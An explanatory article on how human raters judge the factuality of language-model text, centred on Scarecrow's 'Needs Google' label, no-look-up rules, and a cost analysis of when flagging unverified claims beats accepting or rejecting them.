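# Unverified claims and known errors in human ratings of factuality

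## What is a rater asked to judge when checking the facts in a generated text?

A factuality rating is a person's judgment of whether the statements in a text are true. That person is called a rater, though research papers also use "annotator" and "evaluator". Researchers and AI companies collect these ratings on text written by language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Language models write fluent prose in which a false name, date or figure looks much like a correct one.

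Many raters work from memory, sometimes under a no-look-up rule, which forbids searching for information. They will recognize some statements as false but have no idea whether others are true, such as the name of a minor official or the output of a power plant. A rating scheme can count these unverified statements as errors, accept them as true, or give them their own label. The best-documented such label is "Needs Google", part of the Scarecrow scheme that Dou, Forbes and colleagues introduced in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (2021).

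### Who the raters are

*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) audited 2,667 annotation tasks from papers published between 2018 and 2025. The share of tasks that used crowd workers, who take small paid tasks through websites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, fell from 46.7% in 2018–2021 to 25.0% in 2022–2025, while the share with highly expert raters rose from 19.2% to 37.2%. Rating model output made up about half of the recorded uses. The audit covers all kinds of annotation, including hate speech and translation, and a language model extracted the details from papers found by keyword search, so the direction of the trend is more reliable than the exact percentages. Papers mentioned training for the raters in only 21.0% of the 2022–2025 tasks.

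AI companies hire large numbers of contractors. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes hundreds of people who read real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI, summarize what they think the user wanted, then rate and critique a set of replies. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review. OpenAI projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document cited in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026). Mercor, a firm that supplies some of them, calls them experts, but raters' qualifications vary widely. At GlobalLogic, whose workers rate text for Google, generalist raters in the United States start at $16 an hour, according to The Nation (2025). "Super raters" get $20 or more for the same kind of work, usually because they hold a master's or doctoral degree.

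Users ask about many fields, including ones a rater hasn't studied. GlobalLogic's raters could previously skip prompts far outside their expertise. In December 2024, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which relayed reporting by TechCrunch, Google told them to stop skipping such prompts, to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and to add a note that they lacked knowledge of the area. Google responded that raters also judge style and format, and that the ratings help measure its systems but do not directly affect its algorithms. The note records the rater's lack of expertise, but it applies to the whole prompt, so later readers of the ratings can't tell from it which statements the rater could vouch for.

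### What they mark

The basic unit a rater judges is the claim, a single statement that can be true or false by itself. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) has annotators check whether a statement is specific enough for a fact-checker to know how to find relevant evidence. For example, a sentence might say that California and New York introduced incentives for renewable energy, which highlights the importance of sustainability in policy. The part about the incentives is a claim, but the part about what they highlight is an interpretation that no evidence would settle. Advice to the reader and speculation about the future also contain no claims in this sense.

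A sentence may contain several claims, only one of which is wrong, so many schemes have raters highlight and label a specific stretch of words, called a span. Dou and colleagues told their workers to choose the smallest span that contains the problem, because an analyst can widen a span afterwards but cannot narrow it. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026), three researchers highlighted every faulty span in texts that a program had generated from structured data, and labeled each "Incorrect Fact", "Not Checkable", "Misleading" or "Other". Annotators for *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) instead labeled whole claims, and marked a narrower span only when they had found a claim to be false.

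These marks serve to compare models and to train them. For comparison, researchers often turn them into a factuality score, the share of a text's claims counted as true under a stated counting rule:

factuality score = claims counted as true ÷ all claims counted

A text with ten claims, nine of them counted as true, scores 90%. The number counted as true can depend on how the scoring rule treats unverified claims.

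In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) used such marks more directly, to train a language model. Workers compared a model's answers with passages of reference text and highlighted the faults. They seldom agreed on exactly where a faulty span began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a factual fault, so the researchers assessed factuality sentence by sentence. A separate program, called a reward model, learned from the marks to predict such faults. During training, the reward model assigned a score at the end of each sentence the language model wrote, and an algorithm adjusted the language model toward answers with higher scores. In the paper's illustration, a sentence stating that water takes longer to boil at high altitudes receives +0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for factuality.

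That penalty was for "incorrect or unverifiable facts", judged against the passages. Claims that the passages contradicted and claims that they did not settle therefore had the same label in the training data, and the language model had the same incentive to avoid both. That incentive may be sensible for tasks where the answer should rest on supplied documents, but nobody can tell from the label whether the model wrote something false.

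### Truth, knowledge and backing

A single label such as "factual error" can stand for an answer to any of three questions:

- Truth: is the claim true?
- Knowledge: does this rater know whether it is true?
- Backing: does a given source support it?

Whether a claim is true, whether a given source supports it, and whether the rater knows it are separate questions. Nearly every rater knows that Paris is the capital of France, but a document about beekeeping doesn't support that claim. A newspaper with a misprint can support a false claim. Many true claims with excellent sources are unknown to the person rating them.

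Rating forms often use a single question to cover both whether a claim is true and whether a source supports it. In *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (2026), annotators compared generated sentences with a source text and answered "Factual?" with yes or no. The guidelines barred outside knowledge. If the source reports that one named man fainted after a COVID-19 vaccination, a sentence stating that people fainted after vaccination must get a "no" because it generalizes beyond the source, even though it may well be true. A sentence that faithfully repeats a mistake in the source gets a "yes". The student annotators for *VISTA* (2025) also judged "factual correctness" against reference documents and the preceding dialogue. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.832, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This is good evidence that they interpreted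 the documents the same way, but it doesn't show that the documents were correct.

Other forms keep to backing and name it plainly. For *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), annotators saw each claim beside at most ten results from a web search. If the text was a biography, they also saw as many as ten extracts from the Wikipedia article on that person. They answered "Supported", "Not supported" or "Cannot tell from evidence", and no label required them to pronounce on the world at large. (The researchers then grouped "Cannot tell from evidence" with the unsupported claims when they measured agreement with automatic checkers.)

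*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) comes closer to covering all three questions. Its raters, who could search online, labelled each sentence "Accurate", "Inaccurate", "Unsupported" or "Disputed". They could also choose "Can't Confidently Assess" or skip the sentence, though the instructions discouraged skipping. Because the main labels were mutually exclusive, raters still had to decide whether a doubtful sentence was mainly inaccurate or mainly unsupported, but they could indicate separately how confident they were.

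### When the rater does not know

A rater who works from memory has no source to check, so they can't judge whether a source supports the claim. The two remaining questions combine to give four cases.

| | The rater knows | The rater does not know |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is true | The rater can confirm it | True, but the rater cannot tell |
| The claim is false | Known error | False, but the rater cannot tell |

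A known error is a claim that the rater marks as false from prior knowledge. The Scarecrow training material has a clear example, printed on the project's page *Scarecrow*, in which "Japanese Prime Minister Justin Trudeau" announces a halt to all imports and exports. Most readers know without searching that Trudeau was prime minister of Canada. They can reject the claim that he led Japan even if they don't know whether any leader ever announced such a halt.

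In another training sentence, something "was promoted by Dr. Michael Fanning", who is described as executive director of the Foundation for Mental Health Awareness, Inc. The sentence is grammatical and plausible, but almost nobody can tell from memory whether it is true. The foundation may not exist, it may have a different director, or every word may be correct.

Which label a claim gets depends on what the rater knows as well as on the claim itself. Someone who worked at the foundation could judge the Fanning sentence immediately, while a reader who had never heard of Trudeau would be as unable to judge the sentence about the Japanese prime minister as most people are to judge the one about Dr. Fanning. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between their labels "depends on the reader's knowledge".

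If the form offers only "error" and "no error", the rater can correctly label claims they know to be true or false, but has no basis for choosing a label for the rest. A cautious rater who marks everything they cannot confirm will label true claims as errors. A trusting rater who marks only what they know to be wrong will miss false claims. A rater who guesses will get some labels right by luck. In all these cases, the finished data don't show that the rater did not know, because the same labels are used for claims the rater could judge.

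A claim counts as having "no error" when the rater leaves it unmarked, but the rater may have known it was true, only believed it was, or not noticed it at all.

Letting raters say that they cannot judge a statement helps only if the analysts keep those answers separate from rejections. In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* (2021), crowd workers rated short commonsense statements about everyday events, such as what might hinder a plan. One of the five possible answers was "too unfamiliar to judge", which the researchers classed as "no judgement". But when they reported acceptance rates and trained a program to filter statements, they distinguished only "accepted" from "not accepted", so statements that raters found unfamiliar were grouped with those they had rejected as invalid.

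Hiring experts should shrink the right-hand column, but it does not empty it. *DeepFact* (2026) tested PhD-level specialists, all published first authors in the area, on claims from long research reports that AI systems had written in answer to the specialists' own questions. They reached 60.8% accuracy on test claims with established labels. The sample consisted of important and risky claims, so accuracy would probably be higher on ordinary news sentences. Still, the result suggests that a rater can feel sure and be wrong, and will then put a claim in the left-hand column when it belongs in the right, an error the table leaves out.

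A rater who works from memory can put a needs-verification flag on a specific claim that they could accept or reject only after looking it up. In Scarecrow, this flag is called Needs Google. A flagged claim is not necessarily false. Finding out which flagged claims are true requires a second-round check, in which a person or a program looks them up later.

Several labels with similar names record something else:

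- Not checkable: the claim stays unsettled because the evidence is missing or would take too long to find.
- Not enough information: a fact-checker has searched, and the evidence neither supports nor refutes the claim.
- Unsupported: the evidence that someone consulted does not back the claim. Many schemes also put contradicted claims under this label.

The usefulness of a separate flag for unverified claims on a rating form depends on whether raters use it as intended, what later checks find about the flagged claims, and how much a model's factuality score changes when those claims are counted as true, counted as false or left out.

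## How does a "needs verification" label work?

Raters choose a needs-verification flag partly by ruling out the other labels, so the flag can be understood only as part of the whole labeling scheme. Scarecrow is the best scheme to study because Dou and colleagues published its instructions and training exercises along with the ratings. They released a first version in 2021 and presented the scheme at the 2022 annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

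Each rater saw the first sentence of a real news article from January 2020, followed by a paragraph that continued it. The paragraph was roughly 80 to 145 words and punctuation marks long, and came from either a language model or the original article. Raters didn't know which. They marked any problems they found in the paragraph, choosing from ten labels.

### Ten labels in three groups

| Group | Label | What the rater marks | Example |
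|---|---|---|---|
| Language errors | Grammar and Usage | Missing, extra, wrong or misplaced words | "Emoticons" in place of "emotions" |
| | Off-Prompt | Text that has nothing to do with the opening sentence, or contradicts it | Dentist visits in an article about dogs |
| | Redundant | Repeated words or ideas | "Poor service or service that is bad" |
| | Self-Contradiction | A conflict with something earlier in the paragraph | A mall furloughs staff but has no plans to restrict their hours |
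| | Incoherent | Confusing text that fits no other language label | A husband draws a map of cheese toast on a piece of toast |
| Factual errors | Bad Math | Faulty arithmetic or conversion | £1,000 given as $18,868 |
| | Encyclopedic | A claim the rater knows to be false and could correct from a reference work | Justin Trudeau as prime minister of Japan |
| | Commonsense | A breach of everyday understanding | A spa that stitches dresses |
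| Reader issues | Needs Google | A specific claim the rater would have to look up | An artist called Jose Celana works in Pensacola, Florida |
| | Technical Jargon | A specialist term the rater doesn't understand | "Photovoltaic" |

The factual errors are all known errors. Reader issues are passages too technical or obscure for the rater to judge. The *Scarecrow* paper describes them as "not errors, per se", because the reader needs help from outside the text. For example, a careful journalist may well write "photovoltaic" or mention an obscure artist.

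Raters use Technical Jargon for a word they don't understand, and Needs Google for a claim they understand but can't confirm. In one training example, the designer Diane von Furstenberg explains that a gown is a "camisole" and not a "corset". The trainer says they don't know what either word means and marks both as jargon. A rater who knew the garments and knew the statement was wrong should instead mark the whole phrase as a Commonsense error.

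The researchers developed these labels through pilot studies in which 30 crowd workers rated 60 paragraphs a total of 750 times, at first without any fixed labels. The final ten labels are a compromise between linguistic theory, the faults found in real model output, and what ordinary people can learn in an hour or two. The researchers added Needs Google to separate facts that a reader already knows from what they call "trivia". They also invite others to merge labels or use only the three broad groups. Using only the groups would keep unverified claims separate from known errors, but it would put unverified claims in the same group as difficult vocabulary.

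### Marking a span

A rater first drags the cursor over the smallest stretch of words that contains the problem, and the software extends the highlight to whole words. According to the training material, the one exception is when deleting a complete phrase or sentence would fix the text, in which case the rater highlights all of it. Each span gets exactly one label. If the same words have two problems, the rater highlights them twice, so a jargon span can sit inside a Needs Google span.

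In the sentence about Dr. Michael Fanning, the model answer highlights his name and title but not the opening words, "It was promoted by", even though few readers could say whether he promoted anything. The highlighted words also contain two claims, that the foundation exists and that Fanning runs it. A Needs Google span therefore shows where a rater wanted to check something, but counting spans does not give the number of unverified claims.

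After choosing the label, the rater picks a severity from 1 to 3. A 1 means the problem has almost no effect on the text, a 2 means readers can still follow it with difficulty, and a 3 means they can barely understand it. This scale suits a garbled sentence much better than an unverified one. The Fanning sentence is easy to read, so a rater could reasonably give it a 1 whether his job sounded likely or absurd. The training examples for severity are all language errors (a wrong pronoun, the "emoticons" mistake and a rambling passage about a poster), so raters had no example of how to grade a claim they couldn't confirm.

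Finally, the rater writes an explanation in their own words. Explanations of known errors often include the correct fact, such as which connector an iPhone uses, which an analyst can check. Explanations of Needs Google flags are short and mostly restate the label. *Scarecrow* gives "I would need Google to check this" as a typical example. Even with both the severity rating and the explanation, an analyst usually can't tell whether the rater thought the claim was probably true or probably false.

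### Training, pay and the ten raters

The researchers recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk and paid each $40 to take a qualification task that was expected to last about two hours. For each label, workers read a description and examples, then had to find the problem in a short text. They also answered multiple-choice questions about spans that were already highlighted, and finally rated a full paragraph with the real tool.

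The training was worth 100 points: ten exercises at 5 points each, ten multiple-choice questions at 3 points each, and 20 points for the full paragraph. The researchers had found seven faulty spans in that paragraph. Workers who marked at least five of them got all 20 points, and those who marked fewer lost 4 points for each span they fell short. The pass mark was 90. (Another version of the paper describes the requirement as more than 90% on the quiz questions, plus good work on the full paragraph, which the researchers inspected by hand.)

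Only one exercise and one multiple-choice question dealt specifically with Needs Google. They were worth 8 points in total, so a worker could get both wrong and still pass with 92. The training was unusually thorough for crowd work, but passing it is better evidence of understanding the whole scheme than of understanding this label.

Workers then earned $3.50 per paragraph, which the researchers had calculated would come to at least $15 an hour. That allows about 14 minutes per paragraph, although the time workers took varied considerably. Ten workers rated each paragraph, for $35 in fees, because the pilot studies had shown that a single worker had only a low to moderate chance of noticing a given problem. Most of the problems workers marked were real.

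Extra raters mainly catch what others overlook when applying error labels, but they also bring different knowledge when applying Needs Google. If six of the ten raters flag a claim, nobody can tell how many of the other four knew it was true.

### Choosing between a known error and a flag

Scarecrow has a no-look-up rule, which keeps raters on the task of classifying problems rather than researching them. When a statement gives them pause, they can choose between the three closest labels as follows:

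1. If the rater knows that the statement is false, and the correct information would appear in a textbook or on Wikipedia, it is an Encyclopedic error.
2. If the rater knows that it is false, but it would be awkward to find the correction written down in an encyclopedia, it is a Commonsense error. The training material gives the example that a toaster is smaller than a person.
3. If the rater has doubts and would have to go online to settle them, the label is Needs Google.

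A rater can know that a statement is false without knowing the right answer. Another training example is the claim that close to 100,000 astronauts live and work high above the South Pole. Everyone can tell that this number is wrong, even though hardly anyone knows how many people are in space, so it is a Commonsense error. A £10,000 price for an ordinary Samsung phone gets the same label. A rater should flag a number as needing verification only when they find it believable.

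Raters do not have to flag every sentence they haven't checked. The training material limits the flag to specific claims, and lists four typical kinds:

- People's roles, such as whether someone holds a certain job.
- Events, such as whether someone won a particular award in a particular year.
- Dates, such as whether something happened in the year stated.
- Numbers, such as whether something really cost the amount given.

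General knowledge seldom covers these details, but a short search might settle them. Quotations and causal claims can be just as hard to judge from memory. The list doesn't exclude them, but a rater who relied on it would probably flag fewer of them.

One sentence can need more than one label. A training example describes Paul Farmer as chief executive of the International Fund for Agricultural Development in 2010, "when it won the Nobel Peace Prize". The model answer lists two claims to look up, that Farmer had that job and that the fund won that prize. The 2010 prize went to the Chinese dissident Liu Xiaobo. A rater who remembers this should mark the prize claim as an Encyclopedic error, and may still have to flag Farmer's job as needing verification.

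### A solar plant and an acid

One example in the training material is a sentence about an 800-megawatt photovoltaic (solar) plant in Chile, supposedly built "for a record low cost of $129 per megawatt-hour". The model answer has one Technical Jargon span, on "photovoltaic", and two Needs Google flags, one on the plant's size and one on its cost.

The questions attached to these flags are about plausibility. The trainer asks whether a solar plant can be that large, whether dollars per megawatt-hour is a sensible measure, and whether $129 is a reasonable amount. Even if every answer were yes, the trainer still wouldn't know whether anyone had built this plant in Chile at this price.

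A search gives a different result for each flag. The size is believable, since a consortium bid in 2016 to supply power from an 800-megawatt solar project in Dubai, according to RenewEconomy's *New low solar price record set in Chile*. The price is a real Chilean figure, but an old one. pv magazine (2016) gives $129 per megawatt-hour as the price in the country's first large electricity auction, in 2013. By October 2015 the median price for renewables at auction was $79.30, and in 2016 a solar project won a contract at $29.10. The World Bank's *Chile solar auction sets new record low for solar PV* (2017) reports a price of 2.15 US cents per kilowatt-hour, or $21.50 per megawatt-hour, in November 2017. So $129 could not have been a record low in those years. It would also be expensive today, since new solar plants worldwide produced electricity at an average cost of $44 per megawatt-hour in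 2025, according to *Renewable power generation costs 2025*.

Separate flags are useful here because the size is plausible but the "record low" is false. If the rater put a single flag on the whole sentence, whoever checked it later would have to work out which part the rater had doubted. A rater who followed energy prices would not have flagged the cost, because they could have marked "record low" as an Encyclopedic error straight away.

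The choice of label depends even more clearly on the reader in an example about a gas that contains "phyto-romatic acid, a common chemical element in the periodic table". Someone who remembers a little school chemistry can reject this as an Encyclopedic error without having heard of the substance, because acids are not elements. According to the training material, a reader who has forgotten the chemistry but suspects an error should choose Needs Google. Another reader might be confused by the name and mark it as Technical Jargon, and a fourth might trust the scientific tone and mark nothing.

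The claim is equally false in all four cases. If one group of raters uses Needs Google more often than another, the texts they read may contain more obscure claims, or the raters may know less about the subject. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by fixing the evidence in advance. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, a claim about someone's nationality is "Not Checkable" if the input data do not include it, no matter what the rater knows about the person. Scarecrow can't do this because its raters have only their own memories as evidence.

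### "Might be true" or "might be wrong"?

The flag marks claims that a rater would have to look up, but the instructions workers read describe those claims inconsistently. The main definition, which also appears on the project's *Scarecrow* page, reserves Needs Google for a fact or figure "that you suspect might be true" but would have to search for to be sure. Further down the training material, the advice on Encyclopedic errors is to pick it "if you suspect something might be wrong". A third passage applies it to any specific claim that "you're not sure is true".

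Taken literally, the three wordings agree, because a claim that might be true might also be wrong. But people usually say they suspect something might be true only if they lean toward believing it, while "might be wrong" suggests that they doubt it. Workers who each remembered only one of these passages could therefore end up with different rules.

For example, a rater might read a paragraph with ten specific claims and know that two are true and one is false. Of the other seven, four sound plausible and three sound suspicious.

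| How the rater understands Needs Google | Claims flagged | What happens to the other unverified claims |
|---|---|---|
| For claims that are probably true | 4 plausible ones | The rater leaves the 3 suspicious ones unmarked, or labels them errors without knowing |
| For claims that are probably false | 3 suspicious ones | The rater leaves the 4 plausible ones unmarked, just like the 2 known to be true |
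| For any specific claim the rater is unsure about | All 7 | None are left |

The claims the first rater flagged would probably be true more often than those the second rater flagged, even though both had read the same paragraph and knew the same things. The third reading fits the purpose of the label best because it puts every claim the rater can't judge under one label. The *Scarecrow* paper's analysis describes the flag even more broadly, as covering any specific claim that can be fact-checked. A rater who followed that description would also flag the two claims they already knew to be true, and the flag would no longer record what the rater knows.

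The exercises don't settle which reading is right, because workers practiced the label on one false statement and one that contains a true fact. The practice text for Needs Google has Argentines celebrating "over 100 years of independence from Spain in 1916", but Argentina declared independence in 1816. The correct response is to flag a false claim, or to call it an Encyclopedic error if the worker knows the date. In the quiz, each label is the answer to exactly one question, and the question left for Needs Google is about a plan for a statue of Jesse Owens, "four-time gold medalist in the 1936 Olympic Games". Owens did win four gold medals that year, and the fact is fairly famous.

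The training material also calls the flags errors. Workers read that the solar plant sentence has two "Needs Google errors", and the project page lists Needs Google among ten "error types". The paper's table of labels has the same heading, despite the explanation elsewhere that reader issues are not errors. The rest of the task also encourages workers to look for errors. The instructions begin by telling workers that they will mark problems in text written by an artificial intelligence, although the real task also included human writing. In the final training exercise, they have to mark any kind of "badness", with a hint that there are about eight errors to find.

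A worker who sees the flag as an accusation has a reason to save it for claims that look wrong, and may not think an ordinary-sounding job title like Dr. Fanning's counts as "badness". A worker who sees it as a note to a fact-checker will flag the title because they can't confirm it. The Fanning example supports the second interpretation, because its explanation is only about whether the worker knows offhand that he holds the post and gives no reason to doubt it.

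In practice, Needs Google covers everything from claims the rater believed but couldn't vouch for to claims the rater strongly doubted. The published labels don't show how much the rater doubted a particular claim. Averaging over ten raters would cancel out some individual differences in interpretation, but it would not remove any bias caused by the wording, because all ten read the same instructions. Dou and colleagues did not test the competing wordings against each other, and the size of any such bias is unknown.

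Asking later raters one more question could avoid the problem by recording their suspicions separately, so that the label keeps its simple meaning. In *Thresh*, Heineman, Dou and Xu (2023) turned Scarecrow's labels into a template that other researchers can copy and alter, and noted that the labels may need changes for stories or scientific writing. Their software can show follow-up questions under each label, with answers on a scale of two, three or five points. A rater who had chosen Needs Google could then say whether the claim seemed likely to be true, likely to be false or impossible to judge.

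## Why forbid raters to look facts up and still make them flag what needs checking?

A web search would settle many of the claims that Scarecrow's raters flagged. Dou and colleagues ruled out searching to keep raters focused on classifying problems. Raters can spot repetition, contradictions and changes of subject from the text alone, but they may lose track of these if they stop to research a claim, such as one about Dr. Fanning's foundation.

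The rule also suits what the researchers wanted to learn. They describe their central goal as "to collect what people find wrong with text" and argue that the errors worth fixing are those that readers without expertise in language technology can recognize. People reading the news seldom look up every name and figure, so a rater who searched would report errors that ordinary readers miss. That justifies forbidding searches in a study of how a text strikes its readers, but not in a study of how much of the text is true, because raters who can't search would miss plausible falsehoods.

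The rule also gives all raters the same working conditions, although Dou and colleagues do not make this argument. If searching were optional, one rater might spend ten minutes researching the Chilean solar plant, another might accept the first search result, and a third might not search at all. Their labels would then differ partly because of effort. The rule equalizes only the procedure, however, since raters still remember different facts.

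### What the rule saves

Checking facts takes time, so a ban on searching should make ratings cheaper. For comparison, Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, paid workers from the same website to find every factual mistake in computer-written basketball reports and let them use any sources they liked.

| | Scarecrow paragraph | Basketball story |
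|---|---|---|
| Searching | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Length | 80–145 words and punctuation marks | 289 words on average |
| Time per reading | 212 seconds (median), 265 seconds (mean) | About 25 minutes (estimate) |
| Fee per reading | $3.50 | $8 |
| Readings per text | 10 | 3 |
| Total fees per text | $35 | $24 |

With Amazon's 20% charge, the basketball fees come to almost $29 per story. Thomson and Reiter put the full cost at about $30 plus half an hour of their own time.

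A single reading is clearly quicker without searching. Scarecrow's workers spent roughly half as long on each word as raters who searched. The fees don't reflect this difference because Dou and colleagues had expected the work to take much longer. At the median time, the fee works out at about $59 an hour, roughly four times the minimum they had aimed for.

The saving disappears when each text needs ten readings. If a Scarecrow paragraph is about 112 words, ten readings used about 39 minutes of workers' time per 100 words, while three readings of the basketball stories, with searching, used about 26. Thomson and Reiter also spent half an hour on each story themselves, partly to merge the three workers' marks, which raises their figure to about 36 minutes. In fees alone, Scarecrow cost about $31 per 100 words and the basketball stories about $8.

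This comparison is rough. The 25 minutes is the estimate Thomson and Reiter used to set the fee, and basketball statistics are easier to find than details in assorted news articles. Scarecrow's workers were also looking for language errors. A ban on searching also doesn't require ten readers. Three unaided readings would have cost $10.50 per paragraph but missed more of the problems.

Dou and colleagues wanted many readings anyway, so the rule saved them a lot of time. Their 13,056 readings took about 960 hours, and would have taken about 2,100 at the pace of the basketball workers. A project that needs only one reliable verdict on each claim has less to gain, because a few raters who search may take no more time in total than a crowd of raters who don't.

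### Why the rule calls for a flag

Raters who are allowed to search can resolve many of their doubts about whether a claim is true. If they can't look facts up, those doubts remain, and the form needs a place to record them. Otherwise, the claims they doubted can't be distinguished from the other unmarked claims.

Suppose a rater reads 100 specific claims and marks none as errors. The rater knew that 40 were true, did not know whether another 35 were, and did not consider the other 25. If the form has no flag for claims that need checking, all 100 look the same, and a researcher who counts unmarked claims as true will give the text a perfect score. With a flag, the rater can mark the 35 uncertain claims, and someone can look them up later.

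Raters don't flag claims they haven't noticed, so the 25 overlooked claims stay mixed with the 40 known ones. Flagging therefore makes the unmarked claims more trustworthy, but it doesn't verify them.

### When flagging is the cheapest choice

A rater with some doubt about a claim can leave it unmarked, call it an error or flag it. Which choice is best depends on how likely the claim is to be false and how much each kind of mistake costs. Let:

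- p be the rater's probability that the claim is false
- M be the cost of passing a false claim
- F be the cost of calling a true claim an error
- V be the cost of a flag, which is mainly the cost of looking the claim up later

Correct decisions cost nothing. The average cost of each choice is then:

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Leave the claim unmarked | p × M |
| Mark it as an error | (1 − p) × F |
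| Flag it | V |

Flagging is cheaper than leaving the claim unmarked when V is less than p × M, which means that p is greater than V/M. It is cheaper than marking an error when V is less than (1 − p) × F, which means that p is less than 1 − V/F. A flag is therefore the cheapest choice when

V/M < p < 1 − V/F

If accepting a false claim and rejecting a true one each carry a penalty of 10, and a flag carries a penalty of 1, the rater should flag every claim whose probability of being false is between 0.1 and 0.9.

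| Probability that the claim is false | Cost if unmarked | Cost if marked as an error | Cost if flagged | Best choice without a flag | Best choice with a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 1 | Leave unmarked | Leave unmarked |
| 0.3 | 3 | 7 | 1 | Leave unmarked | Flag |
| 0.7 | 7 | 3 | 1 | Mark as an error | Flag |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Mark as an error | Mark as an error |

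Without a flag, the rater has to pass claims whose probability of being false is below a single threshold, F/(M + F), which is 0.5 here, and reject those above it. A claim the rater thinks has a 0.3 probability of being false then passes unmarked. Among ten such claims, about three would be false. The total penalty would be 30 on average for passing all ten, compared with 10 for flagging them.

The claims worth flagging include some that are probably true and some that are probably false. This supports reading Scarecrow's instructions as covering any specific claim a rater is unsure about.

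The band changes with the losses assigned to flags and mistakes. In medical advice, passing a false claim might carry a loss of 50 instead of 10, and a rater should then flag anything with more than a 0.02 probability of being false. If a flag carries a loss of 4 and both mistakes still carry 10, only claims between 0.4 and 0.6 are worth flagging. If a flag's loss is 5 or more, flagging never beats the better of the other two choices. If a program makes the loss from later look-ups very small, the band widens to include nearly every claim the rater isn't certain about.

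The same rule appears in machine learning, where a program with a "reject option" can decline to classify an item it would probably get wrong. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to work that Chow and Hellman published separately in 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) presents Chow's rule for two categories, in which the penalty is 1 for a mistake and c for declining. The program declines whenever the probability of the first category lies between c and 1 − c. Setting c at 0.1 gives the same band of 0.1 to 0.9.

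That paper also points out that the program does not need exact probabilities. If c is 0.2, knowing that a probability is above 0.8 is enough, because the decision is the same at 0.88 and at 0.96. This makes the rule more realistic for people, who would struggle to say whether a claim about Dr. Fanning has a 35% or a 45% chance of being false. They only need to tell whether they are nearly sure it is true, nearly sure it is false or somewhere in between.

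Flags on true and false claims may deserve different penalties. A checker might confirm a true claim with the first search result but have to search for longer before concluding that a false one has no basis. *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) gives formulas that allow for this difference. If the penalty for a flag is 1 on a true claim and 2 on a false one, and the penalty for either mistake is still 10, the band runs from about 0.11 to 0.82. The rater should then be slightly more willing to call a suspicious claim an error.

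A rater who follows the rule can still make poor decisions if they have too much or too little doubt about a claim. In a worked example in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022), a program that relied on its raw probabilities declined to answer more often than it should have. Calibrating the probabilities, so that events given a 30% probability happen about 30% of the time, fixed the problem. An overconfident human rater would instead flag too little, passing or rejecting claims that should be looked up. Scarecrow's instructions also don't specify how serious each kind of mistake is, so each worker had to decide how much doubt was enough to flag a claim.

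### Should raters simply be allowed to search?

The most direct objection to the rule is that it leaves claims unverified that raters then have to flag. With a minute online, a rater could often find out whether a claim is true, which is more useful than a note that someone should check it.

However, searching does not remove every doubt. Thomson and Reiter did not want their workers to spend a long time on a single statement, so even their form had a label for claims that stayed unsettled.

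Permission to search also does not ensure that raters check everything, even when they are knowledgeable and well paid, so they may have overlooked a claim they left unmarked. The basketball workers were regular players or fans who had passed a test that required them to find at least 70% of the known mistakes in a sample story. At least two of the three workers agreed on the type of 397 mistakes in the stories. In 103 of these cases, about a quarter, the third worker had marked nothing. Thomson and Reiter looked at such cases and concluded that the third worker had usually missed a real mistake.

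A search also hides what the rater knew beforehand. If a rater looks up the date of Argentine independence and marks the claim as false, the label doesn't show whether an ordinary reader would have noticed the error. A study can record both judgments by having raters read the text unaided first and then search. Dou and colleagues similarly propose using the Needs Google spans as a dataset for retrieving evidence, but they leave that work to others.

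These replies justify the rule for studies of what readers notice, but not for a project meant to find out whether a model's statements are true, with no second-round check planned. Such a project would end up with a list of open questions, so it should let its raters search from the start. Cost wouldn't justify the rule there either, because ten unaided readings saved little compared with three checked ones.

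### Does a flag let raters avoid judging?

The other main objection is that a rater who could work out that a claim is false may flag it instead, to save effort. Survey researchers have long had the same worry about "don't know" answers to opinion questions. They call this behavior satisficing, which means settling for a response that is good enough to get past the question.

In *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality*, Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002) analyzed nine experiments from three household surveys. People with the least education were the most drawn to the option to give no opinion. The researchers concluded that this option discourages some people from working out opinions they do have, and that it reduces the number of usable answers without improving the rest. Many polling organizations leave it out for this reason.

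Newer evidence is more favorable to offering a "don't know" option. Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, asked 4,810 people in the United States whether they supported eight policies. Half of the participants, chosen at random, saw a "don't know" option, and everyone could skip questions. Those who saw the option gave no opinion 15% of the time, compared with 0.05% (10 of 19,240 answers) for those who could only skip.

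People chose "don't know" most often on difficult subjects. It drew 38.5% of responses on the estate tax, compared with about 6% to 13% on six of the other questions. Participants who knew little about politics chose it about twice as often as those who knew a lot. People who were offered the option and still gave an opinion were more confident in their answers than people who were not offered it. We would expect this pattern if many people choose "don't know" because they don't know, though lazy respondents would also find it most tempting on hard questions.

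Better evidence comes from comparing people's answers with and without a "don't know" option. Without it, the least informed participants split almost evenly on whether to keep the estate tax, as they would if many were guessing. With it, only 39% of the least informed participants who gave an opinion wanted to keep the tax. One participant answered "don't know" the first time, later got the same question without that choice, and wrote to the researchers that the second answer was "forced and therefore invalid".

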